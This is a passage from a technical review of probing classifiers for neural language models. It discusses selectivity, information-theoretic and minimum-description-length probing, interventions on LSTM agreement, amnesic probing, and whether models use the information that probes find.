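| Part of speech | Linear: accuracy, % | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy, % | One hidden layer: selectivity |
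|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

They suggested that word identity is easier to extract from layer 1, and that probes on layer 1 use it to guess the part of speech. If so, layer 2 may represent parts of speech as well as layer 1 does, or better.

The linear probe's results support the claim about word identity, since its accuracy falls from layer 1 to layer 2 by 0.6 points on the real task and by 6 points on random labels. But they don't show that layer 2 represents parts of speech better, because a layer can become more selective just by making words harder to recognize. The paper says that layer 2 is more selective with all probes on both tasks, but in its own results the bilinear probe's selectivity on heads is 6.7 for layer 1 and 6.2 for layer 2.

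The comparison with the untrained LSTM is more useful. A perceptron probe scores about as well on the untrained LSTM as on layer 2, but words are much harder to recognize from layer 2, so probes there must get some of their accuracy from information other than word identity. The similar scores therefore don't show that layer 2 contains nothing learned about parts of speech.

### The case for the strongest classifier

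Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They started from the idea that probing is an attempt to estimate mutual information. If T is the property and R the vector, this is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy gives an upper limit on it:

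cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true ones p. It's never negative, so the estimate, H(T) minus the cross-entropy, can't exceed the true mutual information. A better probe brings the estimate closer to that value. In the exclusive-or case, H(T) is 1 bit. Logistic regression has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so its estimate is zero, while the perceptron's cross-entropy can approach zero, so its estimate can approach the correct value of 1 bit.

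Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the vectors encode linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy, because a probe can't predict a property on new sentences unless the vectors contain information about it. They also objected that selectivity favors probes that memorize poorly. They saw no reason to penalize memorization, since people memorize words when they learn a language. Control tasks also remove ambiguity by giving each word one random label, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb in English, so the ideal solution is a lookup table.

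Their argument undermines probing itself. By the data processing inequality, a network's vectors can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. If every word in every possible sentence also gets a unique vector, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so the two contain the same information. A perfect probe would then measure how much a sentence reveals about its grammar, and would get the same score on any network that meets this condition.

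Averaged word vectors lose word order, so two sentences with the same words in a different order get the same vector. Even a perfect probe couldn't tell them apart, so it makes sense to ask what information these vectors are missing. An LSTM is much less likely to give two different sentences exactly the same vector.

Pimentel and colleagues then tested how much BERT's vectors add to fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. They tested a multilingual version of BERT on eleven languages, and for each estimate they trained 50 probes and kept the best. The initial uncertainty about English parts of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText's to 0.39, a gain of 0.16 bits for BERT. In six of the eleven languages, including Finnish and Turkish, the gain was zero or negative.

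In theory, the gain can't be negative, because BERT's vectors should determine which word they stand for and therefore everything that fastText's vectors contain. The team explained that the probes were far from perfect because they had limited training data. This is a serious problem for the advice to use the strongest probe, because even the best of 50 probes didn't measure mutual information well enough to get the gain's sign right, and its score still depended on how easy the information was to extract.

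### Ease of extraction as the real quantity

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged the objection that a network may make grammatical information easier to extract without adding any. They said ease of extraction needed a rigorous definition, which they didn't provide, and recommended that future work focus on it.

This reply is convincing because many early claims were already about how easily a classifier could extract information. Alain and Bengio measured how suitable a layer was for a linear classifier, and Conneau and colleagues wrote of "readable" information, so the theorem doesn't contradict either paper.

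Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They rearranged the same equation:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

A low cross-entropy can result from vectors that contain a lot of information or from a probe that is good at extracting it. One layer may therefore score better than another only because the probe gets closer to its best possible performance there. But no probe can succeed without the information, because even a perfect probe can't bring the cross-entropy below H(T | R), the uncertainty about the label T that remains once the representation R is known.

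Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that Hewitt and Liang's control, which randomizes the labels, is nearly equivalent to that of Pimentel and colleagues, which replaces the vectors with simpler ones. Measured in cross-entropy, each method has an error equal to the difference between two divergences, plus a constant for the control task. The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the vectors, but in Hewitt and Liang's task the word determines the label and the vector usually identifies the word. If the labels and vectors were independent, no probe could beat guessing on the control task, but a perceptron reached 92.8%.

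The experimental evidence that the two criteria agree is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz compared over 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish, and found rank correlations between selectivity and Pimentel's gain of only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. They still reported that the criteria "highly agree", because these correlations were similar to those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. All of these values are close to zero, which more naturally suggests that the ranking of probes depends heavily on whether researchers measure accuracy or cross-entropy. Belinkov later described the two criteria as almost equivalent in theory and in practice, which seems too generous.

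### Counting bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can extract labels from vectors. In their setup, Alice has a set of vectors with their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the vectors predict the labels well, she can use a probe to compress them. But Bob needs the probe to recover the labels, so the total must include the bits used to describe the probe.

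One method, the online code, avoids sending the probe. Alice sends the labels of a small first block without compression. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | vectors of block i + 1)

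where t₁ is the number of examples in the first block, K is the number of classes and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on blocks 1 to i. With 45 parts of speech, an uncompressed label costs about 5.5 bits. Later, a label costs 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of one half, and 3 bits if it gave it one eighth. A probe that learns quickly from few examples therefore produces a short code.

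The other method, the variational code, includes the cost of the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the code length for the weights, and the second is the average code length for the labels given those weights. In the version that Voita and Titov used, training also removes unnecessary hidden units from the probe.

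They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo, including its layer 0, where a word has the same vector in every context. A perceptron with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random labels better. The variational code took 163 kilobits for the real labels and 267 for the random ones, and the online code took 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. After training, the probe for the real labels had 33 and 49 units left in its hidden layers, while the probe for the random labels had 214 and 137.

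The accuracies are what one would expect, although Voita and Titov describe accuracy as wrong here and code length as correct. Without context, no classifier can always tell whether "light" is a noun or an adjective, whereas a random label never depends on context. Code length also reflects that the real labels follow a simpler pattern, which a small probe can learn.

Code length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. Accuracy sometimes favored layer 1 and sometimes layer 2, while the code was consistently shorter for layer 1, at 85 kilobits compared with 103 for layer 2 in the main run. Selectivity, however, favors layer 2. The random labels were also harder to compress from layer 2, at 612 kilobits compared with 470, which supports the view that selectivity favors that layer because words are harder to recognize there.

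Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger part-of-speech data set, the probe's accuracy was 97.8% with layer 1 of ELMo and 95.7% with a version whose upper layers were random, while the online codes took 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively. The variational and online codes mostly agreed across seven tasks. One exception was deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, where the random version of layer 2 had a slightly shorter variational code than the trained version but a clearly longer online code.

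Code length still depends on the type of probe and how it is trained. It also doesn't show whether the network itself computed the exclusive-or of word order and voice. A perceptron with two hidden units takes few bits to describe and can learn the function from few examples, so the code would be short even if the network had never combined the two.

### Early results that change with the classifier

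In an appendix, Conneau and colleagues repeat their experiments with logistic regression, and most scores change little. With the French BiLSTM-max encoder, for example, the score for subject number falls from 90.3% to 88.1%. That is still well above the 81.9% for averaged word vectors, so the encoder's advantage on this task doesn't depend on the classifier.

Others are less secure:

- Averaged word vectors predict sentence length with 66.6% accuracy using a perceptron but only 54.8% using logistic regression. This is what one would expect if some of the information is in the vector's norm, which a linear classifier can't use well.
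- On coordination inversion, the French encoder's lead over the untrained one shrinks from 7.1 points to 2.7.
- For the BiLSTM-last encoder, training it as an autoencoder seems to help with top constituents when the classifier is a perceptron (78.2% compared with 76.3% untrained) and to hurt when it is logistic regression (72.5% compared with 74.1%).

The amount of training data also matters, as it did in Zhang and Bowman's comparison of trained and untrained networks. Small training sets also leave doubt about two low scores, for agents in Ettinger and colleagues' study and for voice with Shi and colleagues' autoencoder.

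Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to estimate how many examples a comparison needs. They recommended running a small pilot study to estimate the difference between the scores, then collecting enough data that each score is probably within half that difference of its best possible value. For a linear classifier on vectors of 4,096 numbers, they calculated that 40,000 examples keep the error below 5 points, enough to confirm a difference of 10 points.

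That calculation contains a mistake. If each of the classifier's 4,097 weights can take 2³² values, there are 2³² to the power of 4,097 possible classifiers, but they multiplied the two numbers instead. With the correct count, the error limit is above 100 points, which is too high to rule anything out. Their experiments support the method better. In several comparisons using Conneau and colleagues' tasks, the recommended amounts of data were enough to detect the difference at least 80% of the time.

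### Choosing a probe today

Researchers still disagree about which classifier to use. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio and uses linear probes because a non-linear probe might solve the task itself. In preliminary tests, multilayer perceptrons were more accurate but led to the same conclusions. The check is sensible but covers only the comparisons in that study.

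Others report selectivity alongside accuracy. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) calculates it for a linear probe and for a perceptron with 64 hidden units, then subtracts the linear probe's selectivity from the perceptron's. It interprets a negative difference as a sign that the perceptron's extra capacity captures spurious correlations. For Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes on ELMo, the difference would be −21.5, although the two probes were equally accurate on the real labels. A negative difference may therefore mean only that the perceptron is better at memorizing random labels.

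*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) applies selectivity to sentence vectors. For Arabic questions, the best probe on the language model Glot500 reached 85.7% accuracy and a selectivity of 0.20, while a linear classifier on weighted word counts reached 90.9% and a selectivity of 0.92. The 0.92 can't be a plain difference in accuracy, which would be at most 0.909. The paper says its perceptrons are set up so that differences in results reflect the vectors rather than the probe's capacity, but the low selectivity on Glot500 makes that doubtful.

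Researchers can try several classifiers and report how accuracy changes with the classifier's complexity. Belinkov describes a later proposal by Pimentel and others to do this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates three questions: whether the information is present, whether a linear classifier can extract it, and how complex a classifier must be to extract it. In the exclusive-or case, the information is present, but a linear classifier cannot extract it, and a classifier needs two hidden units to do so.

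*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proposes a different restriction. A family of probes should give the same results for two networks whose hidden vectors differ only because the coordinates have been stretched, rotated or shifted, since both networks can perform the same computation. Linear probes meet this requirement because adjusting their weights can undo the change. So do quadratic probes, which can also use squares and products of coordinates. A quadratic probe solves the exclusive-or case with the single product x₁·x₂, which is −1 exactly when the professor is the agent. The restriction therefore still allows a probe to combine information that the network keeps separate.

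## Does the network use the information that a classifier finds?

A probing classifier is separate from the network, so a high score shows only that the network's vectors correlate with some property. It doesn't show that the property influences the network's output, and Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method.

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the network's output is 3·h₁. If h₂ is positive for past-tense sentences and negative for present-tense ones, a linear classifier can identify tense perfectly, yet changing h₂ never changes the output. More generally, if the output is v·h and the classifier's score is w·h, adding δ·w to the hidden state changes the output by δ·(v·w). This change is zero whenever v and w are at right angles, however accurate the classifier is. Real networks have many non-linear steps between a hidden state and the output, so researchers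 usually can't tell from the weights whether the network uses the information. They have to compare the classifier with the network's behavior, or change the hidden states and observe the effect on the output.

### Past tenses in translation

One early comparison of this kind used translation. The English "He made dinner" can become "Hizo la comida" in Spanish, which presents the meal as finished, or "Hacía la comida", which presents it as in progress. French past tenses make the same distinction, which linguists call aspect. A translation system has to choose the tense using clues elsewhere in the sentence, such as "all the time", or the verb itself, since "explode" usually describes a brief event and "own" a lasting state.

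In *Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT*, Vanmassenhove, Du and Way (2017) trained neural networks on three million pairs of film subtitles to translate English into French and Spanish. They labeled 40,000 short English sentences with the tense used in an existing translation, and trained a logistic regression classifier to predict this label from the encoder's vectors. They then checked which tense the networks' own translations used for the 2,000 sentences on which they tested the classifier.

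| Agreement with the existing translation, % | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common tense | 64.6 | 76.7 |
| Classifier | 91.0 | 87.1 |
| Network's translations | 79.1 | 57.7 |

The team concluded that the decoder loses some of the information about aspect. They thought this was probably because a decoder must also choose and order words, while the classifier has only one task. Belinkov cites the study as a case where a probe's performance doesn't match the network's.

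The raw gap between the classifiers and the decoders is poor evidence of lost information, because the classifiers could choose only between two answers and the decoders could write anything. In the published error counts for French, 419 of the 2,000 translations failed the check, but only 143 of those had the wrong one of the two tenses. The other 276 presumably used some other tense, or a wording that the automatic check didn't recognize. In Spanish, the same was true of 678 of the 846 failures, and the team noticed that the network often chose a third past tense. Among translations that used one of the two tenses, the networks agreed with the existing translation 91.7% of the time in French and 87.3% in Spanish, almost exactly as often as the classifiers did. The sentences excluded from this comparison may have been unusually hard, so it doesn't prove that the decoders used everything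 the classifiers found.

The classifier's 91% accuracy also depends heavily on the verb. When Vanmassenhove and colleagues tested only verbs that appear in both tenses about equally often, the classifier reached 77.1% in French, compared with 72.6% for always guessing the more common tense.

### Correct information behind a wrong answer

Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, directly examined a network's mistakes. They worked with Basque, where suffixes on a noun phrase mark its number and its case, which indicates its role in the sentence. In "Kutxazainek bezeroari liburuak eman dizkiote" ("The cashiers gave the books to the customer"), "-ek" marks several givers, "-ari" a single recipient and "-ak" several things given. They removed these suffixes and trained a bidirectional LSTM to restore them. They left the verb forms unchanged. Because a Basque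 verb shows the number of each participant, a network that linked every noun to its verb could predict the missing suffixes.

The team then trained multilayer perceptrons to predict number and case from the hidden state at each word. Accuracy was 95.0% for number and 93.5% for case when the LSTM had restored the suffix correctly, and 74.7% and 69.7% when it had chosen the wrong suffix. The team concluded that the hidden state largely encodes the information needed for the correct answer even when the network gives a wrong one.

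These scores don't fully establish that the network had information it failed to use. A suffix combines number and case, so a wrong suffix can still have one of them right. For example, if the network writes "-ek" on a plural noun that needs "-ak", only the case is wrong. The team also restricted the data for the second pair of classifiers to the network's failures. A classifier trained only on failures can learn to reverse the network's typical errors, for instance by answering "plural" whenever the state points to "singular". There is also no baseline for the failures. On the words that the LSTM handled correctly, always guessing the most common label was right 67.3% of the time for number and 61.7% for case. If the figures for its failures are similar, the classifiers were only about eight points better than this baseline.

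In another test, a linear classifier predicted whether the verb nearest to a word was grammatically connected to it. In sentences with "da" ("is"), the classifier was right 70.2% of the time when the LSTM had restored the suffix correctly and 56.2% when it hadn't. Ravfogel and colleagues wrote that this difference may imply a causal relation. The difference could also arise because complicated sentences make both tasks harder.

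### Singular and plural in a language model

*Under the Hood* combines a comparison of this kind with a direct change to the network's vectors. Giulianelli and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in an English language model. In "The shopkeeper with the keys almost always locks the door", the verb must agree with "shopkeeper" even though the plural "keys" is closer. A noun like "keys", which comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor. The test is whether the model, after reading "always", gives "locks" a higher probability than "lock".

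The model was a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, which Gulordava and others had trained and released along with a test set. The test set has 41 natural sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, made by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type so that the model can't use meaning to find the correct verb. The model preferred the correct verb in 78.1% of the natural sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones.

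To find out where the model encoded grammatical number, the team ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. They labeled the model's vectors at every word "singular" or "plural" according to the main verb, and trained a separate classifier for the hidden state, the memory cell and each of the three gates in both layers, ten in all. The forget gate controls how much of the old memory the LSTM keeps, the input gate how much new information it adds, and the output gate how much of the memory passes into the hidden state.

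The team tested the classifiers on two groups of sentences, those where the model preferred the correct verb and those where it preferred the wrong one. Each group had between 50 and about 100 sentences. The table gives accuracy averaged over all positions in the sentence. Guessing would give about 0.5.

| Component | Lower layer, correct verb | Lower layer, wrong verb | Upper layer, correct verb | Upper layer, wrong verb |
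|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Memory cell | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The upper layer's memory cell gave the best results, and accuracy there differs by 26 points between the two groups. If the classifiers had found information irrelevant to the model's choice of verb, there would be little reason to expect their accuracy to depend on that choice. This difference is better evidence of a connection than the 0.91 alone, though difficult sentences could again be a common cause.

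### Following number through the sentence

The classifiers did best at the subject and the verb, where the number is visible in the word, and worse on the words in between. Yet the model often got the verb right, so it must have kept the subject's number. The team suspected that the model stored the number in a different form during those words.

They tested this by training a separate classifier for each position, from the subject (position 0) to the verb (position 6), then applying each classifier at every position. Neuroscientists use the same procedure on brain recordings. Every sentence had an attractor, like "keys" in the example, at position 3, and the vectors came from the upper layer's memory cell.

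In sentences where the model chose correctly, the classifiers trained at positions 1 to 5 worked about equally well when tested at one another's positions, but those trained at the subject and the verb did poorly at other positions. The team concluded that the LSTM represents number in at least two ways, a short-term "surface" form around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" form for the words that follow. A classifier trained at only one position could therefore miss information that is still present a word later.

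In sentences where the model chose wrongly, accuracy was already lower at the subject and the next word, before the attractor appeared, so the model seems to have recorded the subject's number badly from the start. After the attractor, at positions 4 and 5, accuracy fell below chance. The states must still have carried information about number at that point, although the team concluded that they "contain no information anymore". Without any information, a classifier choosing between two equally common answers would be right about half the time. One that is right only 30% of the time, for example, would be right 70% of the time if its answers were reversed. Since an attractor always has the opposite number to the subject, the memory cell most likely now records the number of "keys" in the form it normally uses for the subject. That would also explain why the model goes on to prefer "lock".

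### Changing the state after the subject

To test whether the information matters to the model, Giulianelli and colleagues used their classifiers to alter its vectors:

1. Train four classifiers to predict the verb's number, one each for the hidden state and memory cell of both layers.
2. Run the language model on a test sentence and pause it after the subject.
3. Apply the classifiers to the current vectors and compare their predictions with the correct number.
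4. Calculate how the vectors would have to change to reduce the classifiers' error, and move them a small step in that direction.
5. Let the model process the rest of the sentence from the altered vectors, and compare the probabilities of the two verb forms.

If the classifier is a logistic regression, the fourth step amounts to

h′ = h + η·(y − p)·w

where y is 1 if the correct answer is plural and 0 if it is singular, p is the classifier's probability for plural, w is its list of weights, and η sets the size of the step. The team chose η = 0.5. If the correct answer is plural and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, the vector moves by 0.05·w. If the classifier gives it only 0.2, the vector moves by 0.4·w. The change is therefore largest where the classifier is most wrong.

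After this intervention, the model preferred the correct verb in 85.4% of the natural sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of the nonsense ones, up from 70.7%. For example, after "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had slightly preferred "suggest", but the intervention made "suggests" clearly more likely and hardly changed the probabilities of the words in between. The team found that the intervention made no strong difference to how well the model predicted ordinary text.

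They described the improvement as large, but on the 41 natural sentences the number of correct answers rose only from 32 to 35. On the 369 nonsense sentences it rose from 261 to 279. That is more substantial, although these sentences are variants of the same 41 and so aren't independent tests.

The team changed the vectors only at the subject, but the model's verb preference several words later shifted as the classifiers predicted. Classifiers applied later in the sentence also became more accurate, even for the gates, which the team hadn't altered directly. Unlike a probing score, the intervention therefore provides evidence that the direction the classifiers found has some effect on the model's output.

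The third step inserts the correct answer into the vectors, and the experiment tests whether that information carries through to the verb. The procedure therefore works only on sentences whose subject's number is already known, and the gain in accuracy doesn't mean that the classifiers can correct the model on their own.

It's also less clear whether the model relies on this direction when nobody interferes. An altered vector may differ from any that the model produces by itself, and it could affect the verb through computations that contribute little to normal processing. *Under the Hood* reports neither of two controls that would help. Moving the vectors toward the wrong number should lower accuracy, and moving them equally far in random directions should have little effect. Most of the errors also remained, as the count fell from 9 to 6 in the natural sentences and from 108 to 90 in the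 nonsense ones. The step may have been too small to correct the rest, or the model may store number partly in a form that these classifiers don't detect.

### Properties that cannot help the network

Another approach is to probe a network for something it had no reason to learn. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built control data sets in which a chosen property had the same value in every training example. If every sentence is in the past tense, for instance, tense can't help a network choose between two answers. They trained networks on such data and then trained classifiers to predict the property from the networks' vectors.

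They did this for tense, subject number and object number, and compared the results with those for networks trained on a smaller amount of ordinary data. Probing performance was similar whether or not the task required the property, even when the networks learned their word vectors from scratch. Grammatical information in pretrained word vectors therefore can't be the whole explanation.

This fits the high scores of untrained encoders. The vectors reflect differences between the input words even before training, and removing those differences would help little on a task that doesn't need tense. The control data might even add another clue, since a word form that never occurs in training keeps its random starting vector and so may stand out.

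A property is hard to isolate completely in natural sentences, because a property such as tense correlates with many other features of the text. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also used artificial strings, where the property was whether a string contained the letter c. They varied how the property related to the main task, from pure noise to a case where it could have explained every correct answer by itself.

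The study shows that a high probing score for a property such as tense is to be expected whether or not the network's task requires it, so the score can't show whether the network needed the property. The study doesn't show that networks ignore tense when their task requires it. Belinkov describes a related finding by Tamkin and others, who replaced the weights of particular layers with random values before training a network further. The layers that mattered most for the later training weren't necessarily those with the best probing scores.

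### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues removed information from the vectors of the language model BERT and measured how the model's behavior changed. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the vectors. They then removed the component of each vector h along the classifier's direction w, replacing h with h − ((w·h)/(w·w))·w, so that this classifier could no longer distinguish the classes. Another classifier might still succeed using a different direction, so they repeated the process many times. They then passed the altered vectors to the layer that predicts words and measured how much worse the predictions became. Removing a property that was easy to predict from the vectors didn't necessarily make the word predictions much worse, and they concluded that high probing performance doesn't mean the model uses the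 information.

Belinkov contrasts this conclusion with that of *Under the Hood*, but both can be right, because classifiers can find information a model uses without always doing so. The studies also tested different things. Choosing between "locks" and "lock" requires the subject's number, whereas a model can often predict a missing word without separate information about its part of speech. Removal also has limits, since deleting linear directions may leave non-linear traces of the property and may delete other information that shares those directions.

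Later studies mostly returned to agreement, where it is clear which information the model should need. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviews several of them:

- In 2021, Ravfogel and others altered BERT's vectors so that they indicated that a word was inside or outside a relative clause. The model's choice of verb form changed as English grammar would require.
- In 2022, Lasri and others removed number from BERT's vectors at different layers, and agreement became less accurate. They also found that BERT encodes the number of nouns and the number of verbs in separate sets of directions.
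- In 2023, Hao and Linzen found that BERT's verb forms depend on a linear encoding of the subject's number. In early layers this encoding is concentrated at the subject, and in middle layers it is spread over several words.

Lasri's result shows why a single classifier may not be enough for an intervention. A direction that identifies plural nouns might have little effect at the verb, just as the classifiers for the subject in *Under the Hood* did poorly when applied a few words later.

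Millière uses these results to set out three conditions for a pattern in a network to represent a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, the network must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong. A successful classifier supports the first condition. A drop in accuracy when the information is removed supports the second, and an improvement when the pattern is corrected, as in *Under the Hood*, supports the third. The early probing studies mostly tested only the first condition.

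Researchers can also run such tests without a probing classifier. Millière describes work from 2024 in which Marks and others found a small circuit for subject-verb agreement in the language model Pythia-70M. The circuit detects the subject's number in early layers, carries this information past the phrase between subject and verb, and uses it in the final layers to favor the matching verb.

### Ease of extraction and later use

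Some early probing results don't depend on whether the network uses the information. Someone choosing a sentence encoder cares about what a new classifier can extract, even if the original decoder ignored it. Whether the network uses the information matters mainly for claims about how the network works, such as the claim that a GRU follows a particular procedure for arithmetic.

There is also some evidence that easily extracted information is more likely to affect a model's decisions after further training. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why BERT relied on a shortcut instead of more reliable information about who did what to whom. Classifiers can recover this information from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy. But when other researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it accepted "the judge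 followed the lawyer" as a consequence of "the lawyer followed the judge", apparently because the words were the same. This shortcut was right for 90% of such pairs in BERT's training data.

Lovering and colleagues suspected that which of two such features a model uses depends on how easy each is to extract and how much evidence the training data contain against the shortcut. They trained several language models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In one data set, the correct rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" fits both, while "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" fits only the shortcut and is ungrammatical.

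They started with 2,000 sentences in which the rule and the shortcut both gave the right answer. Then they introduced counterexamples, which fit only the shortcut, at rates from 0% to 50%, and recorded the lowest rate at which the model became almost perfect. They measured ease of extraction with Voita and Titov's online code, where a shorter code means a classifier learns the feature more quickly.

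Across 20 pairs of rules and shortcuts, language models needed fewer counterexamples when the rule was easy to extract compared with the shortcut. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, but only −0.50 for GPT-2. In a simpler experiment, an LSTM received sequences of numbers, and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the correct rule was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, counterexamples making up 0.1% of the data were enough. When the rule was that the first and last numbers match, the LSTM kept making mistakes even with a large share of counterexamples.

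This supports the idea that ease of extraction has practical consequences, but less directly than it seems. To calculate the code lengths, the team trained the whole model instead of training a separate classifier on a frozen model. Their measure is therefore closer to how fast the model itself can learn a feature than to an ordinary probing score. For the natural-language rules, they calculated it by training the model to distinguish the counterexamples from sentences that fit both the rule and the shortcut. The model has to learn the same distinction in the main experiment, so some correlation between the two measurements is expected. The results also concern which features a model adopts during further training, and they can't show whether a finished network uses a feature that a classifier finds in it.

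Lovering and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't shown ease of extraction to be the cause. They proposed training a model on an intermediate task to change how easily it can extract a feature, then training it on the main task. The intermediate task could be parsing, which another study suggested may make syntactic features easier to extract. If ease of extraction is the cause, the model should then need fewer counterexamples to adopt a syntactic rule.
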